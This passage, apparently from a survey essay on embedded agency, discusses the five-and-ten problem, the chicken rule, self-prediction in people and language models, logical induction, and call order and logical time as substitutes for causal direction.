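The program must also know the order of its list. Otherwise it could not infer from "there is a proof that returning 10 yields nothing" that this is the proof it will find. If it could make this inference without knowing the order, it could also prove in the same way that it returns 10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. A's problem therefore comes from knowing too much about how it reasons.

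### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy called the chicken rule, under which the program performs any action that it proves it will not perform. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) works out the remedy in detail. Slepnev's program first checks, for each possible output, whether its formal system S proves that the program will not give that output. If so, the program gives that output at once. If S proves this for none of the outputs, the program finds a provable payoff for each output and gives the output with the highest one.

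Slepnev proved that the rule works for another decision problem, and the same argument applies to U. S can prove from U's code alone that returning 10 pays $10. Suppose S also proved that returning 10 pays $0. U can't pay both amounts, so S would prove that the program does not return 10. The rule would then make the program return 10, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, it never proves that returning 10 pays $0. The program compares $5 with $10 and returns 10.

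The chicken rule amounts to a counterpredictive switch inside the decider, triggered by the decider's own proofs. If S is sound, the switch never operates, because including it in the code guarantees that S has no proof for it to contradict.

Slepnev writes that the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". If A's run consisted only of ordinary steps, the run would amount to a proof of its output. But to follow this program's run, S would have to prove that certain proofs do not exist, and so prove its own consistency. By another theorem of Gödel's, S can't do that unless it is inconsistent. Someone outside who trusts S can easily work out that the program returns 10, just as any other computer could answer the question that Ismael's computer could not.

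Because S can't refute "A returns 5", we can add the sentence to S's other axioms without contradiction and derive what follows, which gives the supposition some content. One commenter on Slepnev's post at first welcomed this as a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, with one consistent theory for each action. The commenter later found it less interesting, because anyone who could locate the agent in the world, which was the hard part, could get a similar result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyze.

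Benson-Tilsen also worries that the program seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and that it might not keep the rule if it could edit its code. But he proves that no milder fix works for programs of his type. If all one knows is which outputs and payoffs are possible, the only search order that guarantees the best output checks the highest payoff first for every output. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. Any output that S proves the program won't give would appear to have the highest possible payoff, so the program would give one of these outputs, and S would have proved a falsehood.

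A milder idea is that no real machine can be certain of its output, since hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about the case where it does. They also describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It might take the right path if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and many other things would go badly. If the agent always goes left because it expects those bad results, it has learned nothing about where the right path leads. Its uncertainty about what it will do is only about whether its circuits will be damaged, which doesn't help it judge what would happen if it went right while working normally.

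### Whether people can predict their own choices

Several philosophers think that a person who is deliberating has no prediction of her own choice, and that no special rule is needed to prevent one. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that she can't even assign a probability to her choice, a view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". One of their arguments assumes that a person's probabilities can be measured by the bets she would accept. Suppose she is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and someone offers to sell her a $1 ticket that pays $20 if she takes the $5. She should buy the ticket and take the $5, since this leaves her with $24. This is so however unlikely she thought she was to take the $5 before the offer, so her willingness to buy the ticket doesn't measure that probability.

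Wlodek Rabinowicz examined such arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not rule out self-prediction. The betting argument seems too weak for its conclusion. Because the ticket changes the choice she faces, it can't show what she expected to do without the ticket, but she may still have had an expectation.

Levi also worried that if someone is certain she will choose rationally, she can rule out an option as soon as she works out that it is inferior. It is then hard to see how it was still an option. The program that returns 5 appears to be a counterexample to the claim that a decider cannot predict her choice, since it proves what it will return and then returns it. Levi could reply that the program is no longer deliberating once it has the proof. Even if that is right, a designer would still need to know how to stop the program from reaching that point.

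Others hold only that a decider *need not* predict her choice. In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), David Velleman argued that she is free to affirm any of several incompatible statements about what she will do next, because whichever one she affirms will come true. Ismael argues similarly that a decider can leave out evidence about which way she is likely to decide, but allows for influences that bypass the decision, such as hunger, mood or weakness of will, as when someone decides to stop gambling and then gambles.

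Although this argument should apply perfectly to a program, which has no hunger or mood, it only allows the decider to leave the evidence out. A includes the evidence, since its proofs about its decision are among the inputs to that decision.

Alison Fernandes objected in 2016 that accounts like Velleman's and Ismael's presuppose what they were meant to explain. On these accounts, whichever belief the agent forms about her act will be true, but this assumes that she is able to form different ones. Fernandes prefers accounts based on ignorance, in which the agent can't be certain what she will decide while she is still deliberating. The five-and-ten problem supports her objection. A's prediction that it will return 5 is self-fulfilling, just as Velleman's account requires, but A was never free to make a different prediction, because the way it searches had already determined which proof it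 would act on.

Yang Liu and Huw Price argue that much of this dispute is about words such as "prediction", "belief" and "intention". They think both sides rely on the fact that a person normally works out what she will do by considering what to do. This is why being certain that she will take the $10 can't distort her comparison of the two bills: her certainty comes from that comparison. A reasons in the other direction, from a conclusion about what it will return to a conclusion about what the $10 is worth.

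### Agents built to predict themselves

Some recent work studies how well agents can choose when they predict their own actions. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. The original AIXI predicts what it will observe but treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts actions and observations together as one sequence. Joint AIXI can't predict itself exactly, because choosing the best action takes more computing power than any of its hypotheses contain. In that respect, its action is open to it even without a chicken rule.

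Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on an environment that closely resembles U, which pays a reward of 1 when the agent outputs 1 and 0 when it outputs 0. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably certain of this rule. No computer program could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also show that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. The negative result is therefore about the worst case, but it shows that an agent that can't predict its own output can still have a poor grasp of what its outputs lead to.

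Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, treat an agent's uncertainty about itself like any other uncertainty. Their agents learn about a universe that includes them, and they treat each action they consider as evidence about the rest of it, including similar agents. If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge on the truth, including predictions of its own actions. An agent with settled habits will therefore gradually lose its uncertainty about what it will do.

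Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of such agents approach a state in which each agent's behaviour is approximately the best response to *its own beliefs*. That definition allows an agent that always takes the $5 because it believes the $10 is worthless and never finds out otherwise. Self-prediction of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid the five-and-ten error, though it doesn't cause the error.

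Researchers have also tested how well language models, the programs behind chatbots, can predict their own output. In some tasks from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model must name the first, second or third word of an answer it has not yet given, or predict what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. The evidence on such abilities is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics reply that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that each model is most similar to itself.

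Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions with their behaviour on nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models' ignorance of their own outputs resembles an observer's ignorance of a stranger, and doesn't come from the outputs being up to them.

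Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow self-predictions, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting. This is interference in Ismael's sense, and it occurred without anyone designing a system to defy its predictions.

### Engineered ignorance and the human kind

For A and U, the chicken rule does what the first condition was meant to do. The program can no longer establish a conditional about an output by proving that it won't give that output. In Ramsey's terms, it has to find a link between the output and the payoff.

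But the rule is a poor imitation of human openness. A person who hears a prediction of what she will do can defy it if she has a reason to, and can go along with it if she doesn't. Someone who concludes that she will not jump off a bridge has no reason to jump. A program with the chicken rule would perform *any* action that it proved it would not perform, however bad. This does no harm as long as its reasoning is sound, but real reasoners make mistakes, and a single false proof could trigger the very action that the program had best reason to avoid. (The Troll Bridge problem, discussed in a later section, exploits a program's doubts about its own soundness.)

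Ignorance of one's own choice is also the wrong goal. The woman who is sure she will take the $10 shows that a decider doesn't need it, and the agent on the left path shows that it isn't enough. A decider's estimate of an act's consequences should instead be independent of her prediction of whether she will perform it. Ignorance is one way to ensure this when she reasons by proof, because she then has no prediction to misuse.

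A direct test for telling good conditionals from bad ones would be better. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested dismissing "if P then Q" as silly when its shortest proof disproves P or proves Q outright. This is close to Ramsey's distinction between finding a link and ruling out the act. Slepnev answered that he could defeat the test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Changing the axioms can change the length of a proof without changing the link between A's output and U's payment.

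A person deciding between two bills doesn't need this kind of test or a chicken rule. She doesn't yet know what she will do, mostly because she hasn't finished working it out.

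## Limited computing power

A program that has its own source code could try to find out what it will return by running a copy of itself. If this always worked, the program could finish computing its choice before making it, and the second condition on the checklist would fail. Jessica Taylor, who works on agent foundations, argues that it can't always work.

### Why an agent can't outrun itself

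Taylor considers an agent that believes it runs on a certain computer, C. She takes this to imply that the agent and C make the same observations and perform the same actions, whatever policy the agent adopts. The agent could refute the belief by doing something that C doesn't do, and if it knows C's program, there seems to be an easy way:

1. Pick a future step, t.
2. Simulate C for t steps, to find out what C does at step t.
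3. At step t, do something else.

If an agent running on a computer C could simulate C to predict its own action and then do something else, it would act differently from the computer it runs on, which is a contradiction. The agent can't do this because it can't finish the simulation in time. It does its thinking on C, so simulating t steps of C takes at least t steps. By the time the simulation reaches step t, the agent has already acted, and what it has learned can affect only its later behaviour.

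In practice, an agent's simulation of itself would fall further and further behind the agent. If simulating one step takes ten steps, then at step 1,000 the simulation has only reached step 100, and the simulation inside it has only reached step 10.

Taylor's argument covers step-by-step simulation, but it doesn't exclude other ways to learn the result of a computation. The program A from the five-and-ten problem had a proof about the outcome of its own search without going through that search step by step. A defiant agent can't have a reliable shortcut like this, because it would act against the prediction and make it false. But A acts in line with what it proves, so it can know its output early.

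Taylor also considers a much faster computer that runs a copy of C, computes what the copy does at step t, and shows the agent the result before step t. The agent could then do the opposite. Taylor replies that the message is an observation, and the agent's action may depend on it. To predict the agent correctly, the fast computer must show its copy the same message, but it can't write the message until it has computed what the copy will do.

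An agent that does the opposite of what the message predicts is one of Ismael's counterpredictive devices. The fast computer has time to run the copy with every possible message, but each message would be false.

There is no contradiction however fast the outside computer is, so limited computing power can't be the reason. If the agent would return 10 whatever the message was, the fast computer could truthfully show it "10", and the agent would know its output in advance. In general, the argument shows only that an agent can't both know its action in advance and act against that knowledge. Taylor draws the stronger conclusion that an agent can't know its action before taking it, which is true of an agent that has to simulate itself to find out, but not of every agent.

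### What Lloyd proved

Lloyd (2013) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Turing test for free will*, using results about how long computations take. He treats deciders as computer programs that answer yes-or-no questions. Without a time limit, no program can predict what every decider will do, because it would then solve the halting problem (determining, for any program, whether it ever stops). Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit and counts a failure to answer in time as "no". A program can predict any of these deciders by running it until the deadline, but this leaves open whether a general method could always make the prediction within the same time limit.

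Suppose one could. Number the deciders and the questions, and build a new decider, g. When g gets question 1, it predicts decider 1's answer to that question and gives the opposite. It treats question 2 and decider 2 in the same way, and so on. With three deciders, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | no | yes |
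| Decider 3 | no | no | yes |
| g | no | yes | no |

Since the prediction method meets the time limit, g does too, and therefore has a number on the full list. But on the question with that number, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no general prediction method can meet the time limit, and any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts.

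A decider can't in general know her decision without going through a process that takes at least as long as making it. Lloyd writes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself", and he thinks this explains why people feel free.

The word "sometimes" limits the conclusion. The theorem covers methods that work for every decider, and shows only that each such method is slow in some cases. Lloyd also writes that, *on average*, predicting people takes at least as much effort as they put in, but the proof doesn't establish this, or anything about a particular decider. For years Lloyd would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

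The theorem counts steps of computation, not seconds, so it also doesn't prevent an observer from predicting a decision before the decider reaches it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that a modern computer can finish an old computer's program before the old computer does. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist watching someone's brain might know that person's decision first.

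Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a decider asks itself: whether it is a decider, whether it reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, whether it can model itself and others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. That is right if the last question is about all of one's decisions, but A could truthfully say that it predicted *this* one.

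Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, object that whether someone is free can't depend on how fast a computer predicts them. They imagine a cook, John, who makes an omelette with maple syrup one morning because he remembers his late wife. The night before, scientists scanned him and his apartment and locked a computer in a safe to simulate what he would do. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely shouldn't depend on whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast. They think it matters more whether the simulation had to contain something corresponding to his memories of his wife. They conjecture, but have not proved, that successful predictions typically have to contain something corresponding to the process they predict.

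They may well be right about free will, but the second condition on the checklist requires only that the act still be open to John while he deliberates. A computer in a locked safe doesn't affect that, however quickly it finishes.

### Probabilities for facts that nobody has computed

A program that hasn't finished computing its output is uncertain about it. This is called logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that logic already settles but that have not yet been computed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate it with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case we have to look at the coin. Or we might be unsure because it is computing whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which we can work out by thinking for longer, without observing anything.

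Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a necessary truth. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. It would also be certain of its own output from the start, so the probability of any payoff given a different output would be undefined (0/0).

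Garrabrant and colleagues' solution, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences using an imaginary stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 0.6. In the background, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.

The traders are small programs that read the prices and place orders, and even a very simple trader can be useful. One might use only the fact that a certain program can't return both 0 and 1. If the shares in "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" together cost more than $1, this trader sells both and profits whatever the program returns. The prices are acceptable if no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find such prices. Roughly,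 it includes more traders each day, adds up their orders, and chooses prices at which the combined trader doesn't buy or sell anything.

A share in a sentence still needs a value even if nobody ever proves or disproves the sentence. If the market paid out only when a sentence was proven, its prices would measure how likely the sentence is to be provable, not how likely it is to be true. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, logical induction avoids this by considering every assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent with what has been proven so far.

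The market's prices can become accurate long before the claims are proved. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to how G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after checking enough earlier ones. When there is no pattern to find, the prices reflect frequencies, so the market assigns about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit of π is a 7.

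The market can also handle questions about itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. Neither "true" nor "false" is a stable answer, just as Ismael's computer had no truthful answer when someone asked whether it was about to display "no". For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the market's prices approach 50 cents. So a program that can answer in probabilities doesn't need to leave questions about itself unanswered.

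All this is a theoretical ideal, since the algorithm is extremely slow and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### A program halfway through its deliberation

Suppose a program, B, has to return either "sure" or "digit" to a world, V. If B returns "sure", V pays $6. If B returns "digit", V pays as many dollars as a certain digit of π, which is so far out that B needs an hour to compute it. B's code computes the digit, compares it with 6, and returns whichever answer pays more, or "digit" if they pay the same.

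Halfway through the hour, B has read its own code and V's but doesn't yet have the digit, so it gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1. B will return "sure" if the digit is from 0 to 5. It therefore gives a probability of 0.6 to returning "sure" and 0.4 to returning "digit".

Conditional probabilities are now well defined. If B returns "digit", the digit must be 6, 7, 8 or 9, so the expected payment is $7.50. If B returns "sure", the payment is $6. Half an hour later, B finds that the digit is a 2 and returns "sure".

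| Reasoner | Probability that B returns "digit" | Expected payment, given that B returns "digit" |
|---|---|---|
| B, halfway through | 0.4 | $7.50 |
| B, after computing the digit | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| A faster observer, at the halfway point | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

Levi and Spohn would deny that B can assign a probability of 0.6 to an act it is still choosing, but Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defends such probabilities and suggests many uses for them. B's 0.6 seems harmless, because B knows what rule it will follow and is uncertain only about the digit of π that the rule takes as input.

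### Open to one reasoner and closed to another

As the table shows, this kind of openness is awkward because it depends on the observer and the time, which Taylor describes as a sort of relativism. For B at the halfway point, "if I return 'digit'" describes something that might happen. The faster observer already knows that it won't, and so does B half an hour later. On an account that explains alternatives by the decider's ignorance, the claim therefore loses its content for B during that half hour.

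This makes it hard to judge decisions. Suppose a reviewer checks B's work the next day. She knows that the digit was a 2 and wants to say that returning "digit" would have been a mistake because it would have earned only $2. But she also knows that B returned "sure", so she no longer has the uncertainty that made it meaningful to suppose that B returned "digit".

In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, an unreviewed preprint about free will, Clech (2026) suggests a way to decide whose knowledge counts. If a predictor can pass its result to the decider before the act, the two form one system, and for that system the act is no longer open. A predictor with no connection to the decider doesn't affect whether the act is open. Under this rule, an observer who keeps quiet or a reviewer who arrives the next day doesn't undermine B's deliberation, but the rule doesn't give the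 reviewer a counterfactual of her own.

Perhaps Price could accept this too, since he already accepts that causal claims depend on a perspective, but this is a different kind of dependence. His creatures in a region where entropy runs backwards disagree with us about which of two events is the cause. Both groups still identify causes and effects, and if Ismael is right, both are describing the same underlying structure from different perspectives. The faster observer and B don't disagree in this way, because B has an expected payment for "digit" and the observer has none.

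If the reviewer adopts B's standpoint, she gets $7.50 rather than the $2 she was looking for. People do adopt this kind of standpoint with physical choices. Someone who knows that a couple raised their child in Berlin can still work out what the couple should have expected from raising the child elsewhere. The reviewer could likewise set aside what she has learned since the halfway point and ask what B should have expected from "digit".

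The reviewer wants to forget B's output but keep the digit, which is hard because the digit and B's code together imply what B returned. A friend who knows that a match was wet and that nobody struck it has an easier task. She can ignore the fact that nobody struck it, keep the fact that it was wet, and conclude that it wouldn't have lit if someone had struck it.

In a deterministic world, a being that knew the position of every atom would have the same problem with the match, since their positions would imply that nobody struck it. Price makes ignorance part of the causal viewpoint, so such a being would probably not trouble him. The relativity of logical openness is not new in this respect, but it is worse in practice. No human knows enough about the atoms for the problem to arise, whereas the reviewer needs only one digit and a few lines of code. People on Earth also share the direction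 of entropy for their whole lives, while B's perspective lasts less than an hour.

Mathematicians seem able to reason about counterfactuals without this kind of ignorance. Garrabrant and colleagues consider what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993, a mathematician would have answered that there would be non-modular elliptic curves (a kind of curve that many suspected did not exist). The theorem was proved in 1994, so by the rules of logic its falsity now implies that 1 = 2. Yet the older answer still seems better. If so, it must rest on the connection between the theorem and the curves, which mathematicians still knew about after the proof removed their uncertainty.

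### Uncertainty and dependence

Even while B is uncertain, it can't determine from its probabilities what depends on its output. Suppose the hour is cut short and B must answer at the halfway point. Using the figures it has, B would compare $6 for "sure" with $7.50 for "digit", and return "digit". But the ten possible digits average 4.5, so programs that did this with many different digits would earn $4.50 on average, when they could have earned $6 by returning "sure".

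The $7.50 was a correct conditional expectation for a B that was going to finish. If such a program returns "digit", its output is evidence that the digit is high, but it doesn't make the digit high. Once B chooses without looking at the digit, its choice is no longer evidence about the digit, much as picking the doughnut is no longer evidence of a Berlin childhood when someone picks it in order to have had one.

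B could avoid the mistake by noticing that it is no longer following its old rule. Its output would then be unrelated to the digit, and the expected payment for "digit" would fall to $4.50. This repair is sound, but it requires B to know how its output is produced and how V uses it, which B can't learn just from being unsure of its output.

Logical induction doesn't guarantee sensible answers to questions about impossible suppositions either. Garrabrant and colleagues list such answers among the things a good reasoner should have, and they mention a deterministic program considering its own possible outputs as a case where this matters. They see some reason for optimism, because a logical inductor has to give a claim some probability of being true until someone refutes it. If the refutation takes a long time, the inductor's estimates of what would follow from the claim are probably reasonable.

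A numerical example shows how the five-and-ten problem could return. Suppose a program chooses between $5 and $10 every day and has always taken the $5. The market prices "it takes the $10 today" at 0.1 cents and "it takes the $10 today and gets nothing" at 0.09 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 90% chance that the $10 is worth nothing. This is badly wrong, but a trader who sells the second share makes only 0.09 cents. If both prices shrink quickly enough from day to day, the trader's total profit stays small forever, so trading need not correct the ratio. The program then keeps taking the $5, even though it never assigns zero probability to taking the $10.

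V's code contained what B needed. One part computes a digit of π independently of B, and another uses B's answer to determine the payment. The reviewer who knows B's output can read both parts as well as B could at the halfway point.

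## Replacing the direction of time with an order of computation

When the program B chose between "sure" and "digit", it had to keep the digit of π fixed and let the payment vary with its output. The third condition on the checklist requires a direction of dependence that separates fixed facts from those that vary with the output. In the physical case this direction follows time, but arithmetic has no time, so the logical case needs a substitute.

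### How a reversible world gets one-way causes

*Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, another essay by Ismael, traces the physical puzzle to Bertrand Russell, who observed that nothing in modern physics looks like causation at the fundamental level. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later separated the order of events from their direction. According to *As Time Goes By*, he thought reversible laws could show that one event lies causally between two others, but not which end of the chain comes first.

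*Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2024) uses a toy world to show how a direction of time can still arise. Each object has a visible state and an endless row of hidden digits. At each event, the row shifts by one place, and a one-to-one rule combines the digit now at the centre with the visible state. The process involves no randomness and could run backwards. But the hidden digits start out independent of each other and of everything visible, like dice rolled in advance.

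One of their examples has a walker on a number line and a memory that can store its position. A hidden digit determines whether the walker stays put, moves up one or moves down one. The memory then stores the walker's position, and another hidden digit determines a second step. Suppose the walker starts at 0 and moves to 1, the memory stores the 1, and the walker moves to 2. An observer who can't see the digits finds nothing odd in this. If she watched the same run backwards, she would see the walker step from 2 to 1, the number in the memory, although the two had not yet interacted. It would then step to 0. Both coincidences happen in every run, whereas random backward steps would produce both only one time in nine.

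The visible events fit a causal graph of Pearl's kind if its arrows point forwards, but not if they are reversed. In the forward direction, each event's probabilities depend only on the objects that take part in it, while in the backward direction they also depend on what happened elsewhere. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, had already derived a similar graph for a grid of interacting cells. Ebtekar and Hutter derive the growth of entropy and the existence of records from the causal arrow, whereas Ismael starts from entropy. They warn that their world is too simple to settle anything about real physics.

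The model also bears on Price's claim that the arrow depends on the agent. *The fate of causal structure under time reversal* argues against Price that reversing the order of time would not reverse causes and effects, because causal relations that pass the usual statistical tests in one direction generally fail them in the other. The walker is an example. By contrast, *A time-reversible quantum causal model* (Pienaar 2019) describes a class of quantum processes whose statistics are the same in both directions, which leaves room for the observer to contribute the arrow. Ebtekar and Hutter's model partly supports both views. Its arrow points away from the moment when the hidden digits are independent, in both directions of time, so the model could contain creatures like Price's whose arrow is the opposite of ours. But creatures on either side of that moment would find their arrow in the statistics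 around them, and could not reverse it by adopting a different attitude.

### Two theorems and no dice

Suppose again that A is well built and returns 10. Then "A returns 10" and "U pays 10" are both theorems, and each implies the other. But any theorem implies any other, so "A returns 10" is also equivalent to "6288 + 1048 = 7336". A has to let U's payment vary with its output while keeping the sum fixed, and it can't use mutual implication to distinguish the two.

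Using only what follows from U's code helps, because the code doesn't involve 6288. The code guarantees that U's payment equals A's output. But from this equation A can derive both "if I return 5, U pays 5" and "if U pays 5, I return 5". Like Reichenbach's reversible laws, the equation connects the two facts without putting either first.

The statistics that gave the walker's world a direction of time don't help either. Ebtekar and Hutter point out that when every variable has a single fixed value, any graph fits the probabilities, whichever way its arrows point. A's output and U's payment are such variables. No hidden digit makes A return 5 on some runs and 10 on others, so an observer has no pattern to find.

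### The order in which programs call each other

A programmer would probably say the direction is obvious, since U *calls* A. To compute the payment, the machine starts U, reaches the line that calls A, runs A to the end, and uses the result, so it can't finish U before A. This is the usual set-up in the field. For example, *A model of UDT without proof limits* makes the universe a program and the agent a subprogram inside it.

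Call order has an advantage over physical time when something predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. *Controlling Constant Programs* presents the problem as one short program that calls the agent twice, once to fill the closed box and once to decide whether to add the $1,000. The prediction comes before the choice in physical time, but both come after the agent's computation in call order.

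However, call order depends on how someone wrote the program. *Controlling Constant Programs* stresses that a world program like this has no parameters. Its code alone determines its output, and the mention of the agent is not an input that someone could change. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) could copy all of A's instructions into U, leaving no call. If it worked out that A always returns 10, it could replace all of U with "pay 10".

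The failure can also cost money. Now let B be a new program that works by the same rule as A but whose code looks quite different. B always gives the same output as A, and A can prove this. Let U2 be a world that pays B's output in dollars, plus $1 if A returns 5.

| | B returns 5 | B returns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A returns 5 | $6 | $11 |
| A returns 10 | $5 | $10 |

U2 calls both programs, and neither calls the other. If A follows call order, it keeps B's output fixed while it considers its own, so it returns 5, which earns an extra dollar whatever B returns. But B works by the same rule and also returns 5, so U2 pays $6, and the $11 for returning 5 while B returns 10 was never available. If the shared rule had led both programs to return 10, U2 would have paid $10.

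One repair is to let A search for programs equivalent to itself. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (the initials stand for rival decision theories) divides an agent's reasoning into modules. The Simulator module runs a program for a limited number of steps to see what it returns. The Correlator module searches for proofs that two programs are similar in structure and so have the same output. Once A's Correlator has proved this of A and B, A can treat the call to B as a call to itself, compare $6 with $10, and return 10.

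Equal outputs are not enough for this kind of link. A program containing only "return 10" has the same output as A, but A would be silly to think it controls that program. The Correlator's search for structural similarity is meant to exclude such coincidences, but many cases fall between an exact copy and a coincidence. For example, someone could take A's code and replace more and more of its steps with their results, until only "return 10" was left. Nobody has said when A would stop controlling the program.

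Call order is a fact about a program's text, so anyone who traces U will find the same order. It also gives Price's explanation a partial counterpart. Price said that a decider can't affect the past because her deliberation comes between the past and her act. When U calls A, A's deliberation comes between the start of U and the payment, and U can't compute the payment until A finishes. But U2 can call B without waiting for A, so we can't tell from the position of A's deliberation whether B's output depends on the same rule.

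### Logical time

One computation is later in logical time than another if it can take the other's result into account. *Logical Time* (Demski, 2018) introduces the idea with a game of chess. A player considers moving her bishop, plays out a game in her head that starts with this move, loses it, and moves something else. The imagined game is earlier in logical time than the real one, because the real game takes the imagined game's result into account. Someone who predicts another agent is trying to be later than that agent, and two agents who predict each other are competing to be last.

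This ordering handles the equivalent program. If U2 looked up B's output in a table that someone had compiled by studying A, the table would be later than A, even though looking something up in it doesn't call A. The ordering also suits Price's explanation better than call order does. Everything that A works out before it settles on an output is earlier than the output, and everything that takes the output into account is later. A's deliberation therefore has a position in the order, and the facts that depend on A come after it.

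When agents learn about each other only by simulation, the order of computation can't be circular. If A runs a full copy of a predictor and the predictor runs a full copy of A, the simulations nest without end and neither program finishes. Programs that search for proofs don't have this limitation. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

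Two FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. So the statement that both cooperate is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. Each FairBot has taken the other's output into account, though neither comes later in the order of computation. The same essay describes RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning, two RaifBots defect. When the order is circular, more than one outcome can be consistent with it, and which one occurs depends on which statement the programs try to prove.

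One could try to restore the order with proof length. Demski suggests imagining a theorem prover that lists every theorem, with shorter proofs first, so that a fact's place on the list is its logical time. This model has an awkward result for agents facing a predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the predictor can use proofs of any length from the axioms of arithmetic, and the agent searches for proofs of up to N steps in set theory, a stronger system. If N is large enough, the agent takes only the closed box and finds the $1,000,000 in it. The agent's search is finite, so the predictor can follow it to the end and is therefore later in logical time.

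If the agent and the predictor swap systems, the method fails. The agent can now follow the predictor's limited search to the end, so the prediction seems to come before the choice, and the agent concludes that it can't affect what is in the closed box. But set theory is strong enough that the predictor may find a short proof of what the agent will do without running the agent. Its prediction then depends on the agent's output. An agent that treats the contents as settled takes both boxes, and a predictor that has proved this leaves the closed box empty.

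Demski describes this as logical time with two dimensions. The agent is later in one because it uses longer proofs, and the predictor is later in the other because it uses stronger axioms. The agent's weaker system can't show that the predictor's proofs are reliable, so the agent doesn't recognise that the situation is circular. An outsider, however, can see that the agent would do better to act as if it controlled the prediction.

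Logical induction merges the two dimensions to some extent, because a logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to predict what stronger systems would prove. The circle remains, though, because an early inductor can accurately predict a much later one from what similar agents did in similar situations. Demski replies that any prediction made without running the agent has some chance of being wrong, so the later agent always adds a little information. That is true of predictions based on experience, and even a proof from stronger axioms could be wrong, since the axioms could be inconsistent. But the remaining uncertainty doesn't help the agent much, because even if a prediction is right 999 times out of 1,000, the agent still has to decide whether to treat the box as something it controls.

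Demski presents logical time as an aid to intuition and says that it adds nothing formally to a theory of logical causality. Part of logical time is a fact about computations, because a given machine needs a fixed number of steps to run A. But the length of a proof depends on the formal system, and Slepnev could defeat a test based on proof length by changing the axioms. A commenter on Demski's post asks when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. Price's two groups of creatures can disagree about the direction of causes without practical trouble because they live in different regions. But the agent and the predictor are playing the same game, and the agent can lose nearly $1,000,000 if they disagree about which of them is later.

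### Deriving an order from a set of possibilities

*Saving Time* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021) describes the problem as saving the concept of time from the causal loops that decision problems create. *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview on the AXRP podcast, gives chess as an everyday example of such a loop. My guess about your next move influences my move, which influences your next move.

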